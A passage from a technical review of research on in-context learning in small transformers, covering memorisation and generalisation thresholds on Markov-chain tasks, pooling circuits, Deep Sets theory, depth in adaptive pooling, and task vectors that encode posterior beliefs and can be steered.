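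A threshold can also appear without a race. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, studied regression with a simplified attention layer without softmax. They reduced the layer to a single matrix of parameters and calculated its best value directly instead of training it step by step. The solution still changes from memorising to generalising as the number of training tasks grows relative to the number of input dimensions, $d$. Intuitively, $k$ tasks with $k<d$ span at most $k$ dimensions, so the layer can improve on training tasks by ignoring the other directions. With many more tasks than dimensions, the tasks spread almost equally in all directions, so the layer gains little by favouring some over others. Raventós and colleagues also found that the threshold rose roughly in proportion to the dimension, from about $2^{14}$ tasks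 in 8 dimensions to $2^{16}$ in 32.

Gibson and colleagues propose that the two explanations apply to different thresholds, with learning speed determining whether the network generalises at all ($K_1^*$) and capacity determining whether it continues to generalise ($K_2^*$). On this view, Nguyen and Reddy observed only the lower threshold because their network never ran out of capacity, and the calculation by Lu and colleagues cannot show a race because it contains no training process. The regression threshold of Raventós and colleagues is more like $K_2^*$, since their networks generalised temporarily below it. This reading fits the finding that the threshold varied with the size of the small network, but it does not obviously explain why width made little difference in the larger one. The threshold values are not comparable across the studies, because a Markov chain has 90 free numbers,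 a regression task has eight and a labeled item adds only one binary label.

The evidence for $K_1^*$ is stronger than the evidence for $K_2^*$, because direct interventions moved $K_1^*$, while the evidence for $K_2^*$ in the full transformer comes from extrapolation. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* offers a different account, in which a strategy's loss and complexity determine whether training favours it. This could explain temporary generalisation, since a complex memorising strategy may need enough training before its better predictions outweigh its complexity. However, slowing the gradient to one attention pattern changes neither the loss nor the complexity of the available strategies, so this account would also need to include learning speed to explain why $K_1^*$ doubled.

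## How a task vector can support predictions on unseen tasks

Like an induction head, a pooling circuit can handle unseen chains, depending on how much information the pair embeddings preserve and how the decoder has learned to use it. In the experiments described so far, the pooling circuit memorises its training chains, but this is not a necessary result of averaging.

### A vector that holds a table of pair frequencies

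Suppose that λ marks each pair separately. With two states, it needs four coordinates, one for each of the moves A→A, A→B, B→A and B→B. The embedding of a move has a 1 in that move's coordinate and 0 in the others, so the average over a sequence lists how often each move occurred. For example:

$$\varphi = (0.1,\; 0.3,\; 0.3,\; 0.3)$$

If the current state is A, only the first two entries matter. Moves out of A make up 0.4 of all moves, so the decoder should predict A with probability 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and B with probability 0.75. If the current state is B, it should predict each state with probability 0.5. The general rule is

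$$\psi(\mu,\varphi)_\tau = \frac{\varphi_{\tau\mu}}{\sum_\sigma \varphi_{\sigma\mu}} .$$

This rule contains no information about any particular chain, so it works equally well for chains the network was trained on and for new ones. On long sequences it agrees with 2-Gen, and no other predictor can do better on unseen chains. Gibson and colleagues check this by minimising the expected loss of a predictor that is also given the state before the current one. The best prediction is still $T_{\tau\mu}$, so the extra state does not help.

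A feedforward network can carry out the rule in two steps. Let $u_\mu$ be 1 if the current state is $\mu$ and 0 otherwise. A hidden unit that computes $\max(0,\ \varphi_{\tau\mu}+u_\mu-1)$ returns $\varphi_{\tau\mu}$ when the current state is $\mu$ and zero otherwise, since no frequency exceeds 1. With ten states, 100 such units select the ten entries for the current state. A second hidden layer can approximate their logarithms, and the final softmax performs the division.

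The coordinates don't have to correspond to individual pairs, because a decoder can recover the table from any 100 linearly independent embeddings by undoing the linear map that mixes the entries. The number of dimensions is harder to reduce. The pair embeddings don't depend on the current state, so their average has to hold the moves out of every state, which takes $C^2$ entries for $C$ states. An induction head selects the relevant positions before averaging, so its output needs only $C$ entries. The average therefore needs 100 entries rather than 10 when there are 10 states, and 2,500 rather than 50 when there are 50.

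The missing sequence length also affects these predictions. 2-Gen predicts that A follows A with probability (1+1)/(4+2) = 0.33 if the table above comes from ten moves, but 0.25 if it comes from 1,000. With ten states, the correction is still noticeable at the end of a training sequence, when only about 25 moves have left each state. A move that accounts for five of those 25 gets a probability of 0.17 instead of 0.20. To match 2-Gen closely, the decoder therefore needs some indication of how many pairs were averaged. It could use the number of empty entries, since at least 75 of the 100 entries are zero after 25 pairs.

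### Training a network that can only pool

A network could use such a table, but training might not lead it to do so. Gibson and colleagues tested this with the simplified network that they had built to check the pooling circuit. It computes

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\mathrm{MLP1}\big(x_{s_{i-1}}\oplus x_{s_i}\big), \qquad z_n = \mathrm{MLP2}\big(x_{s_n}\oplus\varphi_n\big),$$

where $\oplus$ joins two vectors end to end and $z_n$ contains the ten scores for the next state. Every pair has the same weight in the average, so the network cannot form an induction head. Gibson and colleagues varied the number of training chains $K$ and the dimension of the task vector, $D_\varphi$, and compared the network's loss with that of 2-Gen on training chains and unseen chains.

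| Dimension of the task vector | Few training chains | Many training chains |
|---|---|---|
| Well below 100 | Better than 2-Gen on training chains, worse on unseen chains | Worse than 2-Gen on both |
| About 100 or more | Better than 2-Gen on training chains, worse on unseen chains | Close to 2-Gen on both |

When trained on many chains with a large enough task vector, the network predicts unseen chains about as well as possible without an induction head. To do this, its task vector must preserve the transition statistics. In the memorising transformer, by contrast, linear decoders recovered the chain's identity from the task vectors better than they recovered the pair statistics.

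With few chains, the network memorises even when the vector has room for the full table. A larger vector makes the general rule possible, but memorising still gives a lower training loss when there are few chains. The network learns the general rule only when there are too many chains for memorising to keep that advantage.

### Forcing the full transformer to pool

The simplified network has a deeper decoder than the original transformer and receives pairs that are already assembled, so a transformer might not match its success. Gibson and colleagues therefore trained the full two-layer transformer using up to 4,096 chains, with attention layer 2 forced to spread its attention weight evenly. All four phases, including 2-Gen, appeared once the residual stream was wider than about 100 dimensions.

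This threshold makes sense because the pair frequencies of a long sequence contain about 90 free values, and the current state needs about nine more dimensions. However, a wider stream also has larger feedforward blocks, with four hidden units per stream dimension, so the transformer experiment can't show that the size of the task vector alone causes the change. The simplified network provides better evidence because $D_\varphi$ can change while the rest of the stream stays the same, and it gives a similar threshold.

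These results also limit what we can infer about a network's circuit from a 2-Gen phase. The main transformer has 64 dimensions, too few to fit the full table, and its attention pattern confirms that 2-Gen comes from an induction head. In a wider network, good predictions on unseen chains could come from either circuit. The experiment doesn't show which one a wide transformer would learn if its attention were free, because forcing even attention rules out the induction head.

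Forcing even attention also changes how memorising and generalising compete. In the ordinary transformer, 1-Mem competes with an induction head. With even attention, 2-Mem and 2-Gen use the same attention pattern but differ in what the embeddings preserve and how the decoder uses the average. Which strategy comes first could still depend on learning speed, but that would depend on how fast the feedforward blocks learn.

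### How many chains the decoder can memorise

As $K$ grows, the simplified network eventually stops outperforming 2-Gen on the training chains. Gibson and colleagues use the value of $K$ where this happens as a counterpart to $K_2^*$, the upper threshold that they could only extrapolate for the full transformer. They found it by binary search over $K$, running three trials of 400,000 steps for each setting. A network counted as outperforming 2-Gen if its training loss, averaged over 1,000 steps, was lower than 2-Gen's.

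The decoder made the largest difference. According to the paper's appendix, giving MLP2 two hidden layers instead of one raised the limit from about $10^2$ chains to between $10^3$ and $10^4$. The main text gives a factor of ten, the lower end of that range. A second hidden layer in MLP1 barely changed the limit.

This contrast fits what each block has to compute. MLP1 receives only 100 different inputs, and a single hidden layer with enough units can map each of them to any vector. MLP2 has to map task vectors, which vary between sequences, to $K$ stored matrices. For 1,000 chains, these matrices contain 90,000 free numbers.

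The limit also rises with the dimension of the task vector. The paper's main text calls this increase approximately exponential below $C^2=100$ dimensions, which would mean that each additional dimension multiplies the limit by about the same factor. The appendix calls the relationship non-trivial and reports that the limit grows more rapidly above about 60 dimensions. Because an exponential curve steepens throughout, singling out 60 may mean that the growth factor itself increases there. If so, a single exponential is only a rough summary.

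The criterion for memorising could explain such a change. A network with a small task vector cannot approximate 2-Gen, so it has to recognise most of its training chains to outperform it. As the vector approaches the size of the full table, the network can come close to 2-Gen using the pair frequencies alone, and a little information about the training chains is then enough to outperform it. The measured limit would therefore rise even if the decoder did not store more matrices. Gibson and colleagues counted memorised chains individually in the full transformer, and doing the same in the simplified network could separate the two effects.

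Gibson and colleagues conclude that the main constraint is the decoder's ability to turn task vectors into transition probabilities. A rough count supports this over another possible explanation for the exponential growth, that small vectors have too few distinguishable positions for all the chains. If a decoder could distinguish $r$ positions along each dimension, the vector could label $r^{D_\varphi}$ chains. Even with $r=2$, 20 dimensions would be enough for more than a million chains, far above the limits that Gibson and colleagues measured.

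The trends are more informative than the absolute limits. The full transformer has one hidden layer in MLP2, and the simplified network's limit for one hidden layer is about 100 chains. Yet the transformer can memorise roughly 256 chains completely, and the estimates of $K_2^*$ are between 5,000 and 7,000. One likely reason is that the transformer already has an induction head when it starts to memorise, so it can beat 2-Gen after learning only a little about its chains. It also has connections between blocks that the simplified network leaves out. Finally, a network that would need more than 400,000 steps to memorise its chains counts as above the limit, so the limit partly reflects learning speed.

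### Functions that ignore order

The design of an encoder, a pooling step and a decoder also has a general mathematical justification. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, studied functions whose inputs are sets, so that the order of the elements makes no difference. For elements from a countable collection, they proved that a function $f$ ignores order exactly when it has the form

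$$f(X) = h\Big(\sum_{x\in X} g(x)\Big)$$

for some encoder $g$ and decoder $h$. A sum ignores order, so every function of this form does too. To prove the converse, they number the elements and give element $c$ the code $4^{-c}$. Each element then has its own digit in the sum, which therefore records exactly which elements the set contains, and $h$ can assign any output to each possible sum.

Predicting a Markov chain takes this form if the states are joined into pairs and the decoder also receives the current state. The same pair can occur many times, but the original proof excludes repeated elements. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, extended the proof to finite collections with repeats.

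The theorem guarantees that a suitable encoder and decoder exist, but not that a neural network can learn them. In principle, the sum needs only one dimension. A sequence of 256 states has 255 pairs, so each of the 100 counts lies between 0 and 255 and fits into eight bits. One 800-bit number could therefore hold the entire table. But a standard 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 bits of precision, and the decoder would have to respond correctly to changes in the last digit of the code.

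Wagstaff and colleagues object that such constructions rely on highly discontinuous functions, whereas neural networks compute continuous ones. They prove that if the encoder and decoder must be continuous, the sum needs $M$ dimensions to represent every continuous order-independent function of up to $M$ real numbers, and that fewer are not enough even for the maximum. If a decoder could find the maximum of a set of any size from the sum, one could subtract that element's code and repeat until the whole set was known. The sum would then encode $M$ independent numbers in fewer than $M$ dimensions without losing information, which no continuous function can do.

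This bound does not apply directly to Markov chains, where there are only 100 kinds of pair, so 255 pairs need at most 100 coordinates. But the table of a long sequence can vary in about 90 independent directions, so a network cannot compress it continuously into 64 dimensions without losing information. This is consistent with the thresholds near 100 in both experiments by Gibson and colleagues.

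The pooling circuit also takes an average, whereas the theorem uses a sum. If one coordinate of every code is 1, that coordinate of the sum equals the number of elements, but an average loses this number. Zaheer and colleagues point out a connection to Bayesian statistics that explains why the number matters. For a common class of models, the probability of a data set depends on the sum of the encoded observations and on how many there are. 2-Gen is an example, since it combines the observed counts with counts added by its prior.

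Zaheer and colleagues also tested whether the design works on new distributions. They trained networks to estimate the entropy or mutual information of a Gaussian distribution from 300 to 500 samples, without specifying to the networks that the distributions were Gaussian. The parameters varied between sets of samples, so a network had to learn a general method. A kernel-based method was more accurate when there were few training sets, but the pooling network had a much lower error on the high-dimensional problems when there were many. As with the Markov chains, the pooling design needed a large and varied training set to work on new cases.

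The framework also allows the encoder to depend on additional information. If the encoder receives the current state, it can mark the successor in every pair that starts with that state and output zero for all other pairs. The sum then needs ten entries instead of 100, so a network can save space by using this information before it pools. An induction head achieves much the same result with its attention weights.

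### When later layers can choose what to pool

In a deeper network, what one layer pools can determine what the next layer pools. In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) developed a theory of when this helps. They call task vectors "function vectors". Their networks can pool a fixed total of $B$ numbers, either all at once in a single layer or one per layer in $B$ layers. In the deep version, each layer's encoder can depend on everything that earlier layers have pooled.

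In linear regression, each sequence contains inputs $x_i$ with outputs $y_i=\theta^\top x_i+\text{noise}$, and the task is the hidden vector $\theta$. If the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the average of $y_i x_i$ over a long sequence is close to $\theta$. Averaging $w^\top x_i\,y_i$ therefore gives a noisy measurement of $\theta$ in the direction $w$, and the network must learn which directions to measure.

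If $\theta$ comes from a Gaussian distribution, depth does not help. For one coordinate with prior variance $v$ and measurement noise of variance $\tau^2$, the remaining variance is

$$\frac{v\tau^2}{v+\tau^2}.$$

The measured value does not appear in this formula. The same holds in many dimensions, so the result of an early measurement gives no reason to change the later ones. The best strategy is to measure the $B$ directions in which $\theta$ varies most, and a single layer can do this.

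Raj and Reddy then constructed a distribution in which early measurements do affect which later ones are useful. A simple version has three coordinates: root, left and right. The root is always nonzero. If it is negative, the left coordinate is nonzero and the right one is zero, and if it is positive, the reverse holds. The nonzero one of these two coordinates can be positive or negative, so there are four possible tasks.

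Suppose the network can pool two numbers. A single layer could measure the root and the left coordinate, but this would give no information about the relevant branch whenever the root is positive. It could instead measure the root and (left + right)/√2. This always contains information about the relevant branch, but the signal is weaker by a factor of √2 while the noise stays the same. A two-layer network can measure the root first and then measure the relevant branch at full strength.

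The difference grows as the tree gets deeper. The full experiment uses eight levels, which give 255 coordinates and 256 possible tasks, with measurement noise of 0.1. Raj and Reddy's formulas give the following signal strengths:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the relevant coordinate | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Measuring all coordinates of the level combined | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

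The combined signal drops below the noise at level 4, while the signal from the relevant coordinate stays above it until level 7. Combined measurements may not be the best single-layer strategy, so Raj and Reddy also searched numerically for better ones. The adaptive strategy still had a lower error once the network could pool more than about three numbers.

Trained networks followed these predictions in most respects. On Gaussian tasks, deep and single-layer networks had about the same error. On the tree, a single-layer network with feedforward blocks matched the best single-layer strategy from the search, and the deep network did better. Because the single-layer network already performed about as well as the theory allows for one layer, it was probably limited by a lack of information about the task rather than by having fewer feedforward blocks than the deep network. The deep network still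 fell short of the adaptive strategy, and neither longer sequences nor larger feedforward blocks closed the gap.

A patching experiment tested whether the deep network adapted its measurements to the task. Raj and Reddy recorded the keys, which determine what each layer measures, on a sequence from one task and inserted them into a sequence from another. The error rose sharply when the two tasks were on branches that separate early in the tree and the replacement began in an early layer. It hardly changed when the tasks were closely related or the replacement began in a late layer. If the network had always made the same measurements, replacing the keys would have had little effect in any of these cases. Depth also helped in networks with standard linear or softmax attention, although their errors were higher overall.

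Extra layers can also help for other reasons. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2026), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, find that when the correlations between inputs are the same in every sequence, depth improves linear regression only if the sequences are limited in length. When the correlations change from sequence to sequence, depth can help by letting the network perform several steps of gradient descent, each refining an estimate to reduce its error. The layers in Raj and Reddy's tree experiment instead select which information to collect.

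Training in the tree experiment covers all 256 possible tasks, so the experiment does not test predictions on unseen tasks. It shows that depth can help a network identify a task it was trained on when the number of pooled values is limited. In the Gaussian experiment, the test tasks were new, and depth gave no advantage. The theory implies that depth should also help with unseen tasks if their distribution has a suitable hierarchical structure, but testing this would require a tree with some branches left out of training.

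## Task vectors as posterior beliefs in dice, regression and Markov-chain models

In the two-layer Markov-chain network, the pooled average contains evidence about the task, which MLP2 then converts into a posterior. A deeper network could compute the posterior in its middle layers and keep it in the residual stream. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) looks for such a stored posterior in transformers with 6 to 16 layers.

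The networks were trained from scratch on three kinds of data. In the dice experiment, each task is a six-sided die with a random bias, and a sequence contains 128 rolls. In the regression experiment, each task is a list of six regression weights, and a sequence contains 64 inputs with noisy outputs. In the Markov-chain experiment, each task is a transition matrix over six states, and a sequence contains 192 states. Every network has a 128-dimensional residual stream. The dice and chain networks have six layers, and the regression network has 16. To begin with, each network learned only three tasks.

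### One vector for each task

Let $h_n$ be the hidden state, meaning the residual stream at position $n$ after a chosen layer, and let $\bar h_n$ be its average over sequences from all tasks. The task vector of task $k$ is

$$\theta_k = \lim_{n\to\infty}\big(\mathbb{E}[h_n\mid k]-\bar h_n\big).$$

A task vector is the average hidden state on long sequences from one task minus the overall average. Yan and colleagues estimate it from many sequences and 15 to 30 late positions. When all tasks are equally common, the task vectors add up to zero.

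Gibson and colleagues instead define the task vector $\varphi_n$ as the output of an attention layer on a single sequence, so every sequence has its own. But averaging $\varphi_n$ over many sequences from chain $k$ and subtracting the average over all chains also gives one centred vector per chain, although it comes from an attention output and not from the whole residual stream.

Testing short sequences shows whether a vector is a plain average or a stored posterior. For a given chain, a plain average of pair embeddings has the same expected value at any length, whereas a stored posterior starts near an even split between the tasks and moves towards the true task as evidence accumulates.

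### Four properties of the hidden states

Yan and colleagues describe a stored posterior by four properties that they can measure separately. Here, a token is one item of the sequence, such as a die roll or a Markov-chain state.

1. The network summarises the context. On a long sequence, the hidden state depends almost entirely on the task $k$ and the current token $s_n$, and no longer on the particular tokens that came before.
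2. The task and the token make separate contributions that add up: $h_n \approx \bar h_n + \theta_k + \nu_{s_n}$, where $\nu_s$ is a vector for token $s$.
3. On shorter sequences, the hidden state contains a mixture of task vectors, $h_n \approx \bar h_n + \sum_k b_k\theta_k + \nu_{s_n}$, with weights $b_k$ that are never negative and sum to one.
4. The weights approximate the posterior over tasks: $b_k \approx P(k\mid S_n)$.

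The fourth property implies the third. It also implies the first two on long sequences, where the posterior puts all its weight on the true task.

With three tasks, the mixtures fill a triangle whose corners are the task vectors. Suppose the corners are at (2, 0), (−1, 1.73) and (−1, −1.73), and the corresponding dice roll a six with probability 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. For simplicity, suppose also that the network's input records only whether each roll is a six.

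| Rolls so far | Posterior over the three dice | Point in the triangle | Probability of a six next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (0, 0) | 0.27 |
| 10 rolls, 1 six | 0.58, 0.40, 0.01 | (0.75, 0.67) | 0.15 |
| 10 rolls, 5 sixes | 0.01, 0.10, 0.90 | (−0.98, −1.39) | 0.47 |
| 100 rolls, 10 sixes | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | (1.93, 0.04) | 0.10 |

One six in 10 rolls and 10 sixes in 100 rolls give the same share of sixes, so a plain average would be the same for both. The posterior for the longer sequence, however, is much closer to the first corner. A hidden state with the fourth property therefore already reflects the sequence length.

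### How well the networks fit

To test the first two properties, Yan and colleagues split the variance of the hidden states at the last position into parts. One part is the variance that remains after they fix both the task and the current token. Another is the interaction share, the fraction of the explained variance that depends on the combination of task and token and that adding separate task and token contributions would miss.

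| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice: unexplained | 1.2% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Dice: interaction | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Chains: unexplained | 3.7% | 7.1% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Chains: interaction | <0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 42.0% | 51.2% |

In the regression network, between 4% and 8% of the variance remains unexplained in the layers they report.

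The low figures in the first layers are weak evidence of a task summary, because a hidden state that contained only the current token would also leave no variance unexplained. A regression on the chain network separates the contributions of the token and the task. Of the variance that the token and the network's output scores leave unexplained, the task accounts for only 3% to 5% in the first two layers, but about 70% in the third and fourth. The middle layers are therefore the best place to look for task vectors.

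Additivity fails in the last layers of the Markov-chain network, where the interaction between task and current state accounts for about half of the explained variance. The network must output one column of one transition matrix, so its final scores have to depend on the combination of task and state. Dice do not require this, since the next roll does not depend on the current one, and their interaction share stays below 1.5%. In regression, the output is a product of weights and inputs, and the interaction share rises to 11.7% near the end of the network. Yan and colleagues find that the output scores account for almost all of the late interaction in the chain network. They conclude that the last layers convert the task information into a prediction, so the task no longer has a separate direction.

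A mathematical construction shows that this conversion is possible. It uses the same kind of hidden unit as the decoder for a table of pair frequencies. For each task $k$ and token $s$, one unit outputs $b_k$ if $s$ is the current token and zero otherwise. The next step can weight the stored probabilities by the posterior and add them up. Three tasks and six states need only 18 units. The construction needs a separate direction for every task and every token, which limits a 128-dimensional stream with six tokens to 122 tasks.

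The mixture of task vectors fits the hidden states closely in most layers, but in the last two layers of the chain network it explains only 60% and 52% of the variance. A good fit alone is not very informative, because the token vectors also contribute to it. In the fourth layer of the chain network, the task vectors explain 90% of the variance, but random vectors of the same length explain 58%.

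In a stricter test on the same layer, a regression on the mixing weights explains 98% of the variation in the exact posterior, and the largest weight always belongs to the most probable task. With random vectors, these figures fall to 16% and 72%. The weights start nearly equal and follow the posterior as the sequence grows, as expected if they encode the posterior. Yan and colleagues also recovered nearly the same task vectors without task labels, by clustering hidden states after removing the effect of the current token.

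However, three random tasks are easy to tell apart. Each roll gives about 1.2 bits of evidence on average for the true die over another random die, so the posterior is usually close to certain after a dozen rolls. As in the patching experiment, most positions therefore test whether the network finds the right task, and few test the inside of the triangle, where the posterior is split among tasks.

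### Steering to a chosen mixture

An intervention can test the inside of the triangle directly. Yan and colleagues choose random weights $a_k$ and move the hidden state to the corresponding point:

$$h_n' = \bar h_n + \sum_k a_k\theta_k + (I-P)(h_n-\bar h_n)$$

Here $P$ projects onto the plane of the triangle, so everything outside the plane stays the same. If later layers use the weights as a posterior, the output should become the average of the three tasks' predictions, weighted by $a_k$.

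Steering reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output and this target from 0.11 to 0.03 in the dice network and from 0.23 to 0.06 in the chain network. In the regression network, it reduced the error from 2.8 to 1.1. The predictions therefore follow the chosen mixture closely but not exactly.

Much of this improvement comes from picking the right corner. When Yan and colleagues steered the chain network to the most heavily weighted task alone, the divergence fell from 0.233 to 0.092. Steering to the full mixture lowered it further, to 0.062, which shows that the network also responds to intermediate weights. In a separate comparison, even the exact prediction for the most heavily weighted task matched the target well only near the corners.

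The plane is not enough by itself, because the corners also need the right labels. Yan and colleagues kept the plane of the chain network fixed and changed which point stood for which task:

| Corners used for steering | Divergence from the target |
|---|---|
| No steering | 0.233 |
| Correct task vectors | 0.062 |
| Triangle rotated by 30° | 0.075 |
| Triangle rotated by 60° | 0.112 |
| Two labels swapped | 0.143 |
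| All three labels shifted | 0.198 |

This is stronger evidence about direction than the patching experiment in the two-layer network, which replaced the whole attention output at once. Here, changing two dimensions has the effect that the change in the posterior implies.

### When the context has no short summary

The first property depends on the data. In a Markov chain of order k, the next state depends on the last k states. When Yan and colleagues trained a network on third-order chains with eight states and fixed only the task and the current state, 79% of the variance remained unexplained. Fixing the last three states reduced this to 6%. The same approach works for two-state chains up to order ten, although task and context still interact noticeably at some orders.

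It fails for a language of balanced brackets. Each task is one of the 16,796 strings of 10 opening and 10 closing brackets in which every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one. The program scatters the brackets in order through a sequence of 192 tokens and fills the other positions with random digits, so consecutive brackets can be many tokens apart.

The network's hidden states retain the full list of brackets read so far. Yan and colleagues found that this list left only 2% to 4% of the variance in the hidden states unexplained, while the number of brackets still open, a natural summary of the list, left between 58% and 84%, depending on the layer. From a two-dimensional projection of the last layer, a small classifier could identify with 98.6% accuracy which of 35 possible seven-bracket beginnings the network had read. The hidden state therefore does not settle to a value that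 depends only on the task and the current token.

Whether the network needs the whole history depends on the training set. If all 16,796 strings were equally likely, the number of brackets so far and the number still open would be enough for the best prediction, because they determine how many ways the string can be completed. If the training set contains only a short list of strings, the network needs the history to identify which one is present. Even after identifying the string, it must keep track of its place in it, so a task vector and the current token cannot be enough.

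Yan and colleagues also report that the string and its last three brackets explain almost none of the variance at certain points. This is puzzling, because the string and the position in it determine the history, which explains almost all the variance in the other measurement.

### Unseen tasks and a second set of directions

Training on only three tasks does not require a network to handle others. To encourage generalisation, Yan and colleagues kept three common tasks, which generate 90% of the training sequences, and added up to 1,024 rare tasks that share the remaining 10%. They tested the networks on tasks from neither group. Predictions were closest to those of a memorising predictor when there were few rare tasks, and to those of a generalising predictor when there were many. The generalising predictor uses ridge regression for the regression data and smoothed counts for dice and Markov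 chains.

A dimension argument suggests that predictions for unseen tasks cannot come from the triangle alone. The triangle has two dimensions, but the probabilities of six outcomes have five free values. Halving the spacing between points lets 32 times as many fit into a five-dimensional region, but only four times as many into a plane. If the hidden states for many different dice stayed near the plane, they would have to crowd together, and a decoder that responds smoothly could not give them distinct predictions. The theorem expresses this as a lower bound on the largest distance from the task vectors' subspace:

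$$\text{distance} \;\ge\; \frac{c-\delta}{L} - \frac{C}{2^{d/k}-1}$$

$d$ is the number of dimensions in which predictions vary, $k$ is the dimension of the subspace, $\delta$ is the prediction error, $L$ is how sharply the decoder responds to changes in the hidden state, and $c$ and $C$ are constants. This form of the bound is too weak for the experiments with three common tasks. The theorem's assumptions imply that the first term is at most $C/8$, so the bound can be positive only if $d/k$ is more than about 3.2, and in these experiments it is 2.5. A more detailed version of the bound can still be positive, but neither version gives the direction in which the hidden states leave the plane.

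In the trained networks, the vectors for unseen tasks leave the plane almost at a right angle. The plane explains much of the average hidden state on unseen tasks when there are few rare tasks, but very little when there are 1,024. Because random directions in 128 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, Yan and colleagues checked whether training had produced this separation. They searched the Markov-chain network for the directions that matter most for predicting unseen tasks and followed them through training. Early on, these directions overlapped with the plane five to nine times as much as random ones did. The overlap fell to the chance level as the network learned to generalise, so training did produce the separation.

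The separation is incomplete, because the part of the hidden state inside the plane still reflects which of the common tasks an unseen task resembles.

Two interventions show what each set of directions does. One suppresses the hidden state's component in the plane of the common tasks. The other suppresses its component along a few directions outside that plane. An optimiser chose these directions to do the most damage to predictions on rare tasks. The table gives the damage from each intervention as a percentage of the improvement the network normally gains from reading the context.

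| Suppressed directions | Test tasks | Dice | Chains | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-vector plane | Common | 211% | 132% | 84% |
| Task-vector plane | Unseen | 12% | 13% | −1% |
| Chosen directions outside | Common | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Chosen directions outside | Unseen | 96% | 100% | 85% |
| Random directions outside | Unseen | 3% | 3% | 2% |

Each intervention damages one ability and largely spares the other, a pattern called a double dissociation. Common and unseen tasks played no part in choosing the directions outside the plane, so the selective effect of these directions is informative. The effect held for dice and chains in a repeat with three new random seeds and the layers fixed in advance. Some values exceed 100% because the interventions subtract 1.5 to 2.5 times the component, which reverses it instead of deleting it. In the plane, this reversal can point the network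 towards the wrong task. The separation is clean only in the middle layers. In the first layers the two kinds of prediction still share directions, and in the last layers both affect the same output scores.

The directions outside the plane contain running statistics of the sequence. In the dice network, the current roll and the frequencies of past rolls explain 83% to 94% of the variation in these directions. In the chain network, the current state and the frequencies of the states that followed it earlier explain almost none of the variation in the first three layers but about 80% in the last two. An induction head computes these frequencies. It is not known whether one produces them here, because Yan and colleagues did not trace the attention patterns.

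### Data per task and model capacity

In these experiments, adding rare tasks also leaves less training data for each one. To separate this effect from that of network capacity, Yan and colleagues varied the width of the chain network and, in separate runs, the share of training data that the rare tasks received. They conclude that the shrinking data per task causes the switch to generalising, while capacity only shifts the point at which it happens.

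Networks of width 32 switched at about 32 rare tasks, and networks of width 512 at about 390. Most of the increase had occurred by width 256, where the switch came at about 315. The switch still occurred within the tested range at every width.

When each rare task kept the amount of data it had in the run with 64 rare tasks, the network continued to memorise up to 256 rare tasks. Under the original 10% share, it had switched away from memorising at about 150. This supports the data account, but the number of tasks also seems to matter. Yan and colleagues compare the two predictors using a score that is negative when memorising fits better. At constant data per task, the score rose from −1.45 with 64 rare tasks to −0.56 with 256. In another run, the score was +1.75 with 1,024 rare tasks and about 3,000 sequences for each. Interpolating between the original runs gives about −0.3 for 128 rare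 tasks with the same amount of data each. This comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the common tasks had a much smaller share of the data in the run with 1,024 rare tasks.

The experiments with higher-order chains suggest that tasks are not the best unit for measuring data. In longer runs with eight states, the switch came at about 360 rare tasks for first-order chains, 70 for second-order chains and 10 for third-order chains. Each higher-order chain has many more probabilities to memorise:

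| Order of the chain | Free numbers per chain | Rare tasks at the switch | Free numbers in total | Training sequences per rare task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 360 | 20,000 | 3,500 |
| 2 | 448 | 70 | 31,000 | 19,000 |
| 3 | 3,584 | 10 | 35,000 | 130,000 |

Data per task at the switch differs by a factor of almost 40, while the total number of values to memorise differs by a factor of less than two. Either a fixed data requirement per value or a fixed limit on how much the network can memorise during a run would produce this pattern.

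These findings need not contradict Gibson and colleagues, who attribute the threshold $K_2^*$ to the decoder's limited capacity. Yan and colleagues record which strategy a network uses at the end of a fixed run, whereas $K_2^*$ is the number of chains above which a network would never memorise, however long it trained. Each additional training step supplies more data on each task, so a shortage of data alone can delay memorising but not prevent it. Consistent with this, extending training from 30,000 to 100,000 steps raised the switch point by a factor of about 2.3.

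The networks also differ greatly in capacity. The standard chain network of Yan and colleagues has roughly 1.2 million weights, and 256 of its chains contain about 7,700 free numbers, so it has more than 150 weights per number. Near $K_2^*$, the network of Gibson and colleagues would have to store about seven numbers per weight. It also had more data, with each of 1,024 chains supplying about 125,000 sequences in the main runs. It is therefore plausible that data limits memorising in the larger network and capacity limits it in the smaller one. Training the larger network on thousands of equally common chains, with the data per chain held constant, would test this.

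### Other tests of Bayesian beliefs

Steering shows that a network uses a posterior over tasks it has memorised. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) tests whether transformers can also make Bayesian predictions without memorised tasks, by giving every training sequence a new task. In one experiment, the task is a random one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. After $k-1$ pairs, the output for a new input is equally likely to be any of the $21-k$ unused ones, so the correct uncertainty is $\log_2(21-k)$ bits. It falls from 4.3 bits before the first pair to 1 bit when two outputs are left. A six-layer transformer matched this uncertainty with an average error of 0.003 bits, while a feedforward network of the same size was off by 1.85 bits.

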